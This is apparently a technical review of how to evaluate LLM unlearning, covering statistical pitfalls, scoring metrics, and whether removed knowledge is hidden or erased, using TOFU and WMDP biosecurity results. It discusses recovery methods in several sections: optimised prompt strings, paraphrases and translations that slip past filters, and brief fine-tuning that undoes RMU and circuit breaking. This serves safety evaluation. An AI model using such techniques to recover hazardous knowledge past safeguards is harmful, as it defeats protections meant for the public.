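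When a model's answers vary from run to run, asking each question several times also helps. Miller calculates that if question difficulty is evenly spread, averaging two answers cuts the variance by a third and averaging four cuts it by half. Averaging more answers can cut it by at most two thirds, and an evaluator can get that full reduction without repeated sampling by scoring the probability of the correct option. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives a standard error of 4 points for a paired comparison on the 164 programming problems in HumanEval, which averaging lowers to 1 to 2 points.

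### The best of twenty edits

Evaluators often try many edits and report the one that recovers the most, which exaggerates recovery. Suppose a model has lost the knowledge and guesses on 400 four-option questions. Its score has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{0.25\times0.75/400}\approx 2.2\text{ points}$$

The highest of 20 independent scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value, so the best of 20 edits that have no effect will seem to recover about 4 points. With 40 such edits and the 1,273 biosecurity questions in WMDP, roughly the size of Doshi and Stickland's test, the best will seem to recover 2.6 points.

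To remove this bias, the evaluator can choose the best edit on half of the seed questions and report its score on the other half. The best of 20 useless edits will look about 5.7 points better than chance on the 200 questions used for choosing, but its expected gain on the other 200 is zero. Using only half of the questions for the score widens the confidence interval, though swapping the two halves and averaging the results recovers some of the precision.

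Kaplan's study includes an example of this shrinkage. A preliminary run covered seven kinds of behaviour and found a drop of about 18 points in one of the clearest. Kaplan then wrote new questions for that behaviour and found a drop of about 12 points. The preliminary estimate was imprecise, so chance could account for the difference, but some shrinkage is normal for an effect chosen because it was large.

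An evaluator who tests all the edits and wants to say which ones work needs a stricter significance threshold. If 20 edits have no effect and each is tested independently at the 5% level, the chance that at least one looks significant is 64%. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The library *evalci* (2026) applies this correction to every comparison in an evaluation and can also resample by seed.

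### Mean, worst case and spread

Suppose five edits produce recovery gaps of 1, 0, 2, 1 and 21 points. The mean is 5 and the worst case is 21. The mean describes the effect of a typical rewording if the five edits are typical. The worst case is more useful to a developer who wants to keep the knowledge from anyone willing to rephrase a question, but selection inflates it most.

Another option is the difference between the highest and lowest score, which Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) call the performance spread in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They varied only prompt formatting, such as separators, capitals and the numbering of options. With 10 random formats for each of 53 tasks, the median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest they found for Llama-2-13B was 76 points. None of these models had undergone unlearning, so a wide spread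 in an unlearned model is hard to interpret without the base model's spread for comparison.

Chance also produces some spread in scores. If a model's true accuracy is 30% under each of 20 edits, its scores on 1,273 questions will typically span about 5 points. Jang and colleagues found a barely wider span of 6 points, from 27.4% to 33.4%, for Zephyr with RMU.

Accuracy can miss some kinds of sensitivity altogether. A model that gives a different wrong answer to every wording has the same accuracy as one that always gives the same wrong answer. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, measure sensitivity from probabilities instead. For $N$ wordings $x_1,\dots,x_N$ of a prompt, with responses $y_1,\dots,y_N$ of $L_1,\dots,L_N$ tokens, their index is

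$$\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\frac{1}{L_j}\left|\log\frac{P(y_j\mid x_i)}{P(y_j\mid x_j)}\right|$$

averaged over all the prompts in a dataset. If two wordings lead to the same one-token answer with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, the index is log 2, or about 0.69.

The index does not depend on the correct answer, so a model that always refuses in the same words scores as well as one that always answers correctly. It is useful alongside accuracy. If unlearning raises the index much more on target questions than on benign ones, the model has probably become sensitive to some cue in the target questions. The results also suggest varying the prompt's layout first on multiple-choice questions, where it had the largest effect (1.12 for Llama-2-7B, compared with 0.16 for paraphrases), and paraphrasing first on open questions, where it usually mattered more.

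### What to score

All these metrics need a score for each answer, and the choice of score can create or hide sensitivity.

| Score | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen option | Simple, with a known chance level | Counts guesses as knowledge and refusals as ignorance |
| Probability of the correct answer | Registers small changes | Needs access to the model's probabilities, and depends on the exact answer string |
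| Word overlap with a reference answer | Works for open questions | Rewards shared phrasing |
| Rating by a judge model | Accepts any correct wording | The judge makes mistakes, and the cut-off is arbitrary |

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, compared two scoring methods on ordinary models. They asked Gemma-2 the same science questions with 12 prompt templates. When they took the option with the highest probability as the answer, accuracy ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a judge model read the written answers, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The paper also reports a range of 17 points for the judged scores, but 12 scores with that standard deviation can't span more than about 2.5 points. Most of the apparent sensitivity therefore came from the scoring. Subtracting the base model's change removes some of this error, but an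 evaluator who finds a large recovery should still confirm it with a different scoring method.

Word overlap can rank a wrong answer above a right one. *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (Miao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the reference answer "The author of the Harry Potter series is J.K. Rowling." The correct reply "J.K. Rowling is their author" reproduces only 2 of the reference's 10 words in order, while a wrong reply that changes only the name reproduces 8.

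A judge model should avoid this mistake but may not. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty et al., 2026) used a judge to rate from 0 to 1 how much of a TOFU answer a reply reveals, and counted any rating above 0.2 as a leak. A human reviewer agreed with the judge on seven of ten replies. Of the other three, the judge had counted two plausible but wrong replies as leaks and had rated one that revealed the fact at only 0.19.

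Over 1,280 replies, the judge's ratings correlated with word overlap at 0.92. Gupta and colleagues take this as support for the judge, but it could also mean that the judge rewards phrasing. They report that four unlearned models leaked in 73% to 84% of replies to adversarial prompts, compared with 87.5% for the base model. TOFU's reference model has about 40% word overlap with answers it has never seen, so it might often pass a threshold of 0.2 as well. Without the reference model's score, we can't tell how much of the leakage is knowledge.

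### Extraction strength and calibration

Two groups that compared metrics for unlearning both recommend extraction strength, which measures how much of the original answer a model must see before it can complete the rest exactly. If the answer has $T$ tokens and the model needs the first $k$, the score is

$$1-\frac{k}{T}$$

A model that needs 3 tokens of a 10-token answer to reproduce the rest scores 0.7, and one that reproduces the whole answer from the question alone scores 1. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) notes that a single late mismatch can distort the result. If the model gets only the last token wrong, but does so however much of the answer it is given, $k$ is 10 and the score is 0.

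In *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) chose extraction strength from five candidate metrics. They scored models from 24 combinations of base model, unlearning method and forget-set size, then scored them again after four interventions: adversarial prompts, brief retraining, reading answers from the middle layers, and random changes to 5% of the tokens. A good metric should rank the models in much the same order before and after an intervention. Extraction strength was the most stable overall, and its advantage was clearest under retraining and reading from the middle layers.

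They also recommend equalising retention before comparing removal. Their method mixes the weights of the base model, $\theta_B$, with those of the unlearned model, $\theta_U$:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta_B+\alpha\,\theta_U$$

and uses the largest $\alpha$ at which the mixture keeps a set share of the base model's score on retained questions. This changed the picture for gradient ascent, which had brought extraction strength close to zero on forget and retain questions alike. The table shows the scores on the forget set after mixing, for Llama-2-7B and 5% of the TOFU authors. The percentages are shares of the base model's score.

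| Method | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.774 | 0.413 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.703 (91%) | 0.477 (115%) |
| Gradient difference | 0.339 (44%) | 0.317 (77%) |
| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | 0.095 (12%) | 0.152 (37%) |
| Refusal tuning | 0.550 (71%) | 0.350 (85%) |
| NPO | 0.110 (14%) | 0.278 (67%) |
| RMU | 0.403 (52%) | 0.388 (94%) |

All six methods left a larger share of the base model's score on the reworded data than on the original. So did 27 of the 36 combinations of method, model and forget-set size that Wang, Han and colleagues tested. This is fairly good evidence that unlearning acts more strongly on the original wording, although $\alpha$ may have differed between the two columns.

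These data also show that the recovery gap can be large even when rewording lowers the unlearned model's score. For RMU, rewording lowered the base model's score by 0.361 and the unlearned model's by 0.015, so the gap is 0.35. The recovery share is −163%, because its denominator is only 0.009. The share of the base model's score that the unlearned model keeps under each wording is easier to interpret here.

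Mixing is useful for ranking methods, but it puts some of the old weights back. Perturbation tests of a model planned for release should use that model, not the mixture.

### Testing the metrics on models with known histories

In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tested 12 metrics on a one-billion-parameter Llama model. To measure each metric's faithfulness, they trained 30 models on the facts about TOFU's forgotten authors, in varied forms such as biographies and paraphrases, and 30 on similar data without those facts. The faithfulness score is the probability that a randomly chosen model with the knowledge scores higher on the metric than one without it, so a useless metric would score 0.5.

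Robustness was tested by modifying several hundred unlearned models in two ways. The first was storing the weights at lower precision, which adds no knowledge, so a reliable metric shouldn't jump. The second was retraining on the forget set, after which the metric should rise no faster than it does when a model that has never seen that data is trained on it. The overall score is the harmonic mean of faithfulness and robustness.

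| Metric | Faithfulness | Robustness to lower precision | Robustness to retraining | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorisation (share of tokens predicted correctly) | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio (TOFU's comparison of right and wrong answers) | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Answer probability | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
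| Word overlap | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |

The agreement with Wang, Han and colleagues gives some support for extraction strength, though both groups used TOFU. Neither test shows that a metric can detect cue-dependence. The 60 models in the faithfulness test either learned the facts or didn't, and none had learned to withhold them in response to a name. To check for cue-dependence, an evaluator still has to compute extraction strength on both versions of each question.

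### DCUE, a test without a reference model

Miao and colleagues address a different problem, the lack of a reference model outside benchmarks like TOFU. Their metric, DCUE (Distribution Correction-based Unlearning Evaluation), applies when a developer has fine-tuned an open model on private data and then made it unlearn some of that data.

1. A language model picks out the core tokens of each answer, such as "J.K. Rowling". A manual check found 96% to 97% of these choices correct.
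2. The evaluator records the probability that the unlearned model and the original open model each give to the core tokens, on the forget set and on a validation set that neither model has seen.
3. For each set, the evaluator finds the largest vertical distance between the two models' cumulative distributions, known as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. Call it $S_f$ for the forget set and $S_v$ for the validation set.
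4. The corrected distance is $\max(S_f-S_v,\,0)$. Subtracting $S_v$ allows for the general effect of fine-tuning on the retained data.
5. A significance test turns this distance into a p-value. A high value means that the unlearned model looks as if it had never seen the forget set.

The correction works much like the subtraction in the recovery gap. In simulations with Phi-1.5 and Llama-2-7B, it almost always gave nearly the same p-value as a comparison with a real reference model.

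The p-value is a poor final score because it depends on the number of questions as well as on the amount of forgetting. For Phi-1.5, which had not yet unlearned anything, it was about $10^{-5}$ with 2% of the data in the forget set, $10^{-27}$ with 10% and $10^{-60}$ with 20%. At the 20% setting, gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B raised the p-value a hundred-million-fold, from about $10^{-51}$ to $10^{-43}$, but it was still effectively zero. With very few questions, even a model that remembers everything could pass. The corrected distance, reported with an interval, would be a better measure.

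DCUE also uses the usual questions, so unless the evaluator repeats it on edited questions, it can't detect knowledge that reappears when a question is reworded.

### Keep recovery and collateral failure apart

The two gaps should be reported separately rather than combined into one score, because recovery matters to whoever wanted the knowledge removed, while collateral failure affects people with harmless questions. A model with gaps of 0.21 and 0.24 has the same total as one with gaps of 0.45 and 0, but the two models would need different fixes. In Dang and colleagues' tests, for instance, training with random noise helped only with collateral failure.

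The ranking can also depend on the formula. Dorna and colleagues scored eight unlearning methods on forgetting, privacy and general ability, then combined the three scores with a harmonic mean. Gradient difference came last, with 0.97 for forgetting, 0.003 for privacy and 0.79 for general ability. An ordinary average would put it second. Six of the eight methods scored higher than the reference model on forgetting, so a higher score doesn't always mean better unlearning, and no average can show this.

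Pooling different cues also hides problems. Kaplan's overall score across seven kinds of behaviour did not change, although two of them had clearly shifted. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, the model unlearned with RMU leaked in 95% of replies to text-completion prompts and 70% of replies to multiple-choice prompts. Outside unlearning, *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) reports score changes separately for replaced words and altered sentence structure.

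A useful results table would have one row per cue, showing the underlying accuracies of both models, the recovery gap or collateral gap with its interval, and the number of seed questions. It should also include the number of edits the evaluator tried, counting those that recovered nothing.

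## What passing or failing the tests shows about removal

If an unlearned model fails a set of target questions and then answers them after an edit that supplies no information, the answers must have come from its weights, so unlearning did not remove the knowledge. Failure under every edit is much weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone, because testers may not have tried the edit that would bring it back.

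Both inferences rest on premises that an evaluator can check.

| Conclusion | Premise | How the premise can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The knowledge was still there | The edit contains no clue to the answer | A translation or definition gives the answer away |
| The knowledge was still there | A model without the knowledge would not improve as much | Guessing, inference from other facts or solved examples explain the gain |
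| The knowledge is gone | The model can still answer comparable benign questions | Unlearning damaged the model in general |
| The knowledge is gone | The tests cover every condition that could restore the answer | The developer tuned the method to the tests, or the answer returns after further training |

Recovery alone doesn't show that the cue had blocked the answer. Showing that also requires the base model's results and a control edit.

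### How much information can an edit add?

Feng, Xu and colleagues argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) that some tests add information to a model, which evaluators then mistake for leftover knowledge. In one example, an automatic search found a 100-token string that raised an unlearned model's accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions to about 55%. Picking one of four options takes 2 bits of information, so the right answers to 55% of about 1,300 questions take about 1,430 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry about 15 bits, so the string can carry about 1,500 bits, enough to encode those answers.

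This calculation shows only that the answers would fit. The search used fewer than ten questions, so it had no direct access to the other answers. In a more relevant experiment, Feng and colleagues trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B on the test questions until it had memorised them, then used seven questions to search for a string that worked on this copy. The same string raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. They conclude that it carried knowledge into the model. But the string may instead have helped the model use clues in the answer options, since three larger models tested by O'Brien and colleagues scored 50% to 55% without seeing the questions. Testing the string with the questions removed would help show which explanation is right.

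By the same arithmetic, edits that are identical for every question, such as an irrelevant opening passage, can add little information. Choosing the best of 40 passages can add at most $\log_2 40\approx 5.3$ bits, less than the 6 bits needed to specify three answers. Edits written separately for each question are riskier, because 2 bits per question are enough to reveal every answer. For instance, a language model that knows the answer might translate the correct option more carefully than the others. Evaluators can check for this by showing the edited options, without the question, to a model that lacks the knowledge.

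Feng and colleagues propose two principles: a test should add as little information as possible, and it should reflect the ways people will use the model. For the first, they suggest that evaluators report an "injection budget", a limit on how much information a test may add. They also recommend the adversarial compression ratio as a demanding test of whether a model has memorised a text:

$$\frac{\text{tokens in the text}}{\text{tokens in the shortest prompt that makes the model output it exactly}}$$

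If an 8-token prompt produces a 20-token sentence, the ratio of output length to prompt length is 2.5, and the model probably supplied much of the sentence. A high ratio after unlearning is strong evidence that unlearning failed, but a low ratio is inconclusive because a model can know a fact without having memorised a particular sentence.

The second principle reflects how much the results changed with the answer format. With an optimised string in front of the questions, accuracy was 53.9% when the model's most probable letter counted as its answer, but only 26.3% when its written response did. This makes it more likely that the string helped the model choose among the options, although a model may also recognise an answer that it can no longer write.

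### Solved examples and practice

Training on solved examples can improve a model's score without revealing any of the test answers. Feng and colleagues wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's 200 invented authors and fine-tuned Phi-1.5, which predates TOFU and so had never seen these authors, on 100 to 500 of them. Its accuracy on the held-out questions rose considerably. They attribute this to patterns shared across authors. This explanation requires all ten questions about an author to be on the same side of the training/test split, because one question can reveal part of the answer to another.

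O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect of practice with the multiple-choice format on models trained from scratch with and without text about dangerous biology. Further training on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents, with relevant biology filtered out, raised the filtered model's accuracy from 33.9% to 35.8% on the questions that are hard to guess from the options. The unfiltered model improved from 43.6% to 45.6%. Practice therefore added about two points for both models, far less than the larger recoveries after unlearning.

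Feng and colleagues also cite a result by Łucki and colleagues, who took a model unlearned with RMU and trained it on five examples from the retain set. Its accuracy on the biosecurity questions rose from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the base model's 64.4%. That is about 400 more correct answers, and the model can't have learned all of them from five examples.

### Wordings that already worked better

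Some wordings make any model, unlearned or not, more likely to give the correct answer. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) compares nine kinds of English paraphrase. For each pair of kinds, it counts how often the correct answer to the same question is more probable with one kind than with the other.

After unlearning with SimNPO, paraphrases that change a modal verb, such as "can" or "must", won 67.6% of these comparisons, the most of any kind, but they had won 77.7% before unlearning. The ranking of all nine kinds also changed little, with a rank correlation of 0.88. Most of the apparent loopholes were therefore preferences the model already had. Changes in sentence or discourse structure are a better candidate for a real effect, because their win rate rose from 37.3% to 44.2%. Win rates are relative, so they don't show how much knowledge remained under any wording.

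### A damaged model can pass every prompt test

Jang and colleagues' results suggested that a damaged model can look robust because it fails regardless of the prompt. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*. They applied six main unlearning methods to Yi-6B and Qwen-2.5-7B, once or in up to 100 successive rounds, then briefly retrained the models to see what returned. For Yi-6B, the forget set was arXiv abstracts and GitHub code.

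The table shows the results for Yi-6B after 100 rounds of gradient ascent.

| Condition | Accuracy on the forget set |
|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 78.9% |
| After unlearning | 0.00% |
| With paraphrased prompts | 0.03% |
| With five examples from the forget set | 0.01% |
| After retraining on the forget set | 78.2% |
| After retraining on the same amount of unrelated text | 65.7% |

Benign questions would have revealed broader damage to the model, whereas the paraphrases alone would suggest perfect removal. With a slightly lower learning rate, accuracy on the retain set fell from 65.5% to 6.2%, and accuracy on a five-option test of common sense fell to 19.6%, about chance.

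Xu and colleagues conclude that unlearning had suppressed the information without deleting it. However, predicting abstracts and code depends heavily on general skill, which retraining on any ordinary text could restore. A model that had never seen these documents would probably also score well above zero, and without one for comparison, it isn't clear how much of the 65.7% reflects knowledge of the forget set. Retraining on the forget set itself is even harder to interpret because it teaches the material again. In several runs it raised accuracy above the original level, twice to 83.8%.

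Failure to recover after retraining can also be a sign of damage. With a much higher learning rate, retraining on the forget set brought Yi-6B back to only 2.1% on that set and 1.8% on the retain set. Xu and colleagues call this outcome irreversible and catastrophic forgetting, to distinguish it from the lasting, targeted forgetting that developers want.

They found one possible case of the latter, using a method that updates only the most influential weights. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 27.8% and reached only 31.5% after retraining on unrelated text. Retained accuracy also fell substantially, from 65.5% to 51.4%. They describe the forgetting as "seemingly irreversible". That caution is about right, because they didn't retrain this model on any of the forget set, and retraining on 10% of it had been enough to restore the models in their main experiments.

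### Passing by recognising the topic

A method can also pass paraphrase tests by getting better at recognising questions it should block. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) decides when to steer the model away from an answer by using sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. Its results were identical on original and paraphrased questions, as expected from embeddings trained to match paraphrases. This doesn't show whether the model's weights still contain the facts.

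A filter that withholds answers can also depend on surface cues. *ICCU* (2026) reports that a guardrail classifier handled paraphrases well but became much less reliable in other languages. ICCU's own filter stayed reliable because it uses a multilingual embedding model. Adding translations to a test suite would therefore reveal the classifier but not ICCU's filter, even though both work by withholding answers. Test items that developers haven't seen help prevent deliberate tuning to the test, but they can't reveal a filter that recognises the topic however it is worded.

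### Hidden or erased?

Further training can reveal knowledge that no edited prompt restores. Doshi and Stickland recovered most of the lost accuracy by fine-tuning on unrelated text, and Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, tried to find out why this happens. They estimated each neuron's influence on the correct answer as

$$A=h\,\frac{\partial P}{\partial h}$$

where $h$ is the neuron's activation and $P$ is the probability of the answer. A positive value means that the neuron supports the answer, and a negative value means that it works against it. If unlearning erased a fact, the positive influence should shrink. With most of the methods they tested, the negative influence grew by more than the positive influence shrank. This suggests that much of the original support remained and that other neurons had learned to counteract it.

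Their method, SSIUU, penalises this growth in negative influence. To compare it with other unlearning methods, they unlearned facts about celebrities and TOFU authors from Llama-3.2-3B, then retrained the models on either 10% of the forget set or 1,000 general instructions. They tested the retrained models on the rest of the forget set.

| Method | Celebrities, after 10% of the forget set | Celebrities, after general instructions | TOFU word overlap, after 10% of the forget set |
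|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68.4% | 16.7% | 48.7 |
| Gradient difference | 48.1% | 33.3% | 45.4 |
| DPO | 31.6% | 15.3% | 87.4 |
| RMU | 52.6% | 14.3% | 88.0 |
| SSIUU | 14.8% | 13.3% | 31.8 |

The celebrity scores were all zero before retraining because Yang and colleagues kept only the questions each model got wrong. The questions have three options, so a model that guessed after retraining would get about a third right. None of the scores after retraining on general instructions exceeds that. On Qwen-2.5-3B, gradient ascent reached 63.6% in the same test, which guessing can't easily explain.

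Retraining on part of the forget set gives stronger evidence, especially for gradient ascent and RMU. But the celebrity percentages are imprecise, since they appear to come from only about 20 questions per model, and each is the highest score from several learning rates. DPO and RMU recovered almost all of the original word overlap of 90.4 on TOFU. The scores of 45 to 49 are weaker evidence, because TOFU's reference model reaches about 40.

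Unlearning isn't always this easy to reverse. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) found that whether the forgetting lasted depended on how much unlearning had disturbed the rest of the model. They ran 50 rounds of unlearning and then retrained the models on other facts from the same category. The forgetting achieved before the loss on retained text had risen by 0.1% survived, but retraining usually reversed the forgetting achieved after that point.

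Sondej and Yang argue that careless unlearning breaks general representations shared by many facts, and that later training on related text repairs them. Their method removes the shared components before calculating each weight update. The 0.1% threshold may not apply elsewhere, because they found it by trial and error as the highest value at which the pattern held. But the experiments are a reason to test how long the forgetting lasts instead of assuming that every unlearned model still contains the answer.

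### Slow relearning doesn't prove absence

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) shows that a model without the target knowledge does not always take longer to relearn it, so relearning speed can be a misleading test of removal. Glarou and Jaggi trained models of up to about a billion parameters after filtering medical documents out of the training data. In one version, they also interrupted training at regular intervals to apply gradient ascent to some of the removed documents.

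They then fine-tuned the largest models on medical papers and counted the tokens each needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model could. The model trained only on filtered data needed 0.10 million tokens. The model trained with gradient ascent needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many, even though it had already processed more medical text. Active suppression can therefore make relearning harder than filtering alone does.

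Fan and colleagues found that unlearned models' vulnerability to further training differed considerably depending on whether they were retrained on the target subject or fine-tuned on something else. An evaluator should report results for both and give the same training to a model that never had the knowledge, for comparison.

### Comparing with a model that never learned the material

A reference model is the strongest comparison because its scores reflect any help from solved examples and accidental clues, as well as guessing and inference. If the unlearned model does worse than the reference model on the same edited questions, unlearning has probably damaged the model or taught it to withhold answers.

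The two models must otherwise have had similar training, which is rarely affordable for large models. In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) tried to replace this comparison with measurements inside a single model. They subtracted the internal representation of an anonymised question from that of the original, leaving mainly the effect of the name. For a known subject, these differences should point in similar directions. Their measures separated questions about Harry Potter from questions about TOFU's invented authors in all ten models tested.

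Familiarity may not explain all of this separation. The Harry Potter questions concern one series, while the 100 TOFU questions must cover at least five authors. Questions about different people would probably point in more directions even if the model knew them all. A better control would be 100 questions about one invented series. After unlearning, the best of these measures had an absolute rank correlation of about 0.5 with the amount of knowledge that solved examples could recover, and the sign of the correlation depended on the recovery method. The measures from Peleg and colleagues are therefore a useful additional signal but can't replace a reference model.

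For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens, some on unfiltered data and some on data filtered to remove documents related to dangerous biology. They also applied circuit breaking, a method similar to RMU that scrambles a model's internal representations of the target text, to the unfiltered model. We can therefore compare a model that was never trained on most of the material with one that was trained on it and then had it suppressed.

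| Test | Filtered model | Model with circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Somewhat higher score | Somewhat lower score |
| Each answer scored separately | About chance | Slightly higher score |
| Sixteen solved examples first | Higher score | Lower score |
| Passage containing the answer first | Answers well | Often fails |
| Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text | No return of the knowledge | Rapid return |

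A model that merely lacks the knowledge can pass the passage test by reading the answer and repeating it, so a model that fails must be reacting to the topic or have trouble reading such text. Contrary to a common assumption, a high score after solved examples doesn't prove that a model has hidden knowledge, because the filtered model scored higher than the suppressed one even though it had less to recover.

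The filtered models also give a realistic floor for WMDP, well above the 25% expected from guessing. The model with the weaker filter scored 41.2% on the full set of biosecurity questions, compared with 52.8% for the unfiltered model. On the questions that are hard to guess from the options, it scored 33.9%, compared with 43.2% for the unfiltered model.

No one seems to have run a full set of cue perturbations on filtered and unlearned models side by side. O'Brien and colleagues varied the answer format, solved examples and supplied passages. A fuller comparison would add paraphrases, aliases, translations and benign questions matched for keywords. It would take fairly little effort, since O'Brien and colleagues released their models.

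The filtered model is a very useful comparison but an imperfect reference, because its filter also relied on surface cues and would need checking. The filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178, and the strong version removed every flagged document. Text that explains the same facts in plain words could have stayed in the training data, so a plain-language question might reveal knowledge that the filtered model learned. The listed terms also appeared less often in its training data, which could lower its score on harmless questions containing them.

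### When withholding is enough

Whether hidden knowledge matters depends on what the developer promises and who controls the model. A company that keeps the weights private and offers only a chat interface can monitor requests, block answers and update its filters. If its goal is to stop users from getting certain information, a reliable filter may be enough. Keeping the knowledge can even be useful, for instance to give trusted researchers access to it.

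Cue-sensitivity still matters when users can reach a model only through an interface. If a filter misses questions in another language, users can get the information without access to the weights, and if it reacts to harmless keywords, it blocks answers that ordinary users should get. The perturbation tests are still useful here, but they measure how well the system withholds answers, not whether the information has been removed from the model.

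The case for withholding is much weaker once the weights are public, because anyone can remove an external filter or retrain the model. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, while the filtered models withstood 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of target text. They point out that this isn't much text in absolute terms, although suitable training data may be expensive to collect. Companies that let customers fine-tune a private model face a milder version of the same problem.

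Withholding information also isn't enough if the developer has promised to delete someone's data. Feng and colleagues cite the right to erasure in European and Californian privacy law as one motive for unlearning. A model that still contains a person's details but doesn't output them doesn't obviously satisfy an erasure request.

Even after removal, a model with a search tool may still need a filter, because O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking helped, but none of the combinations withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together.
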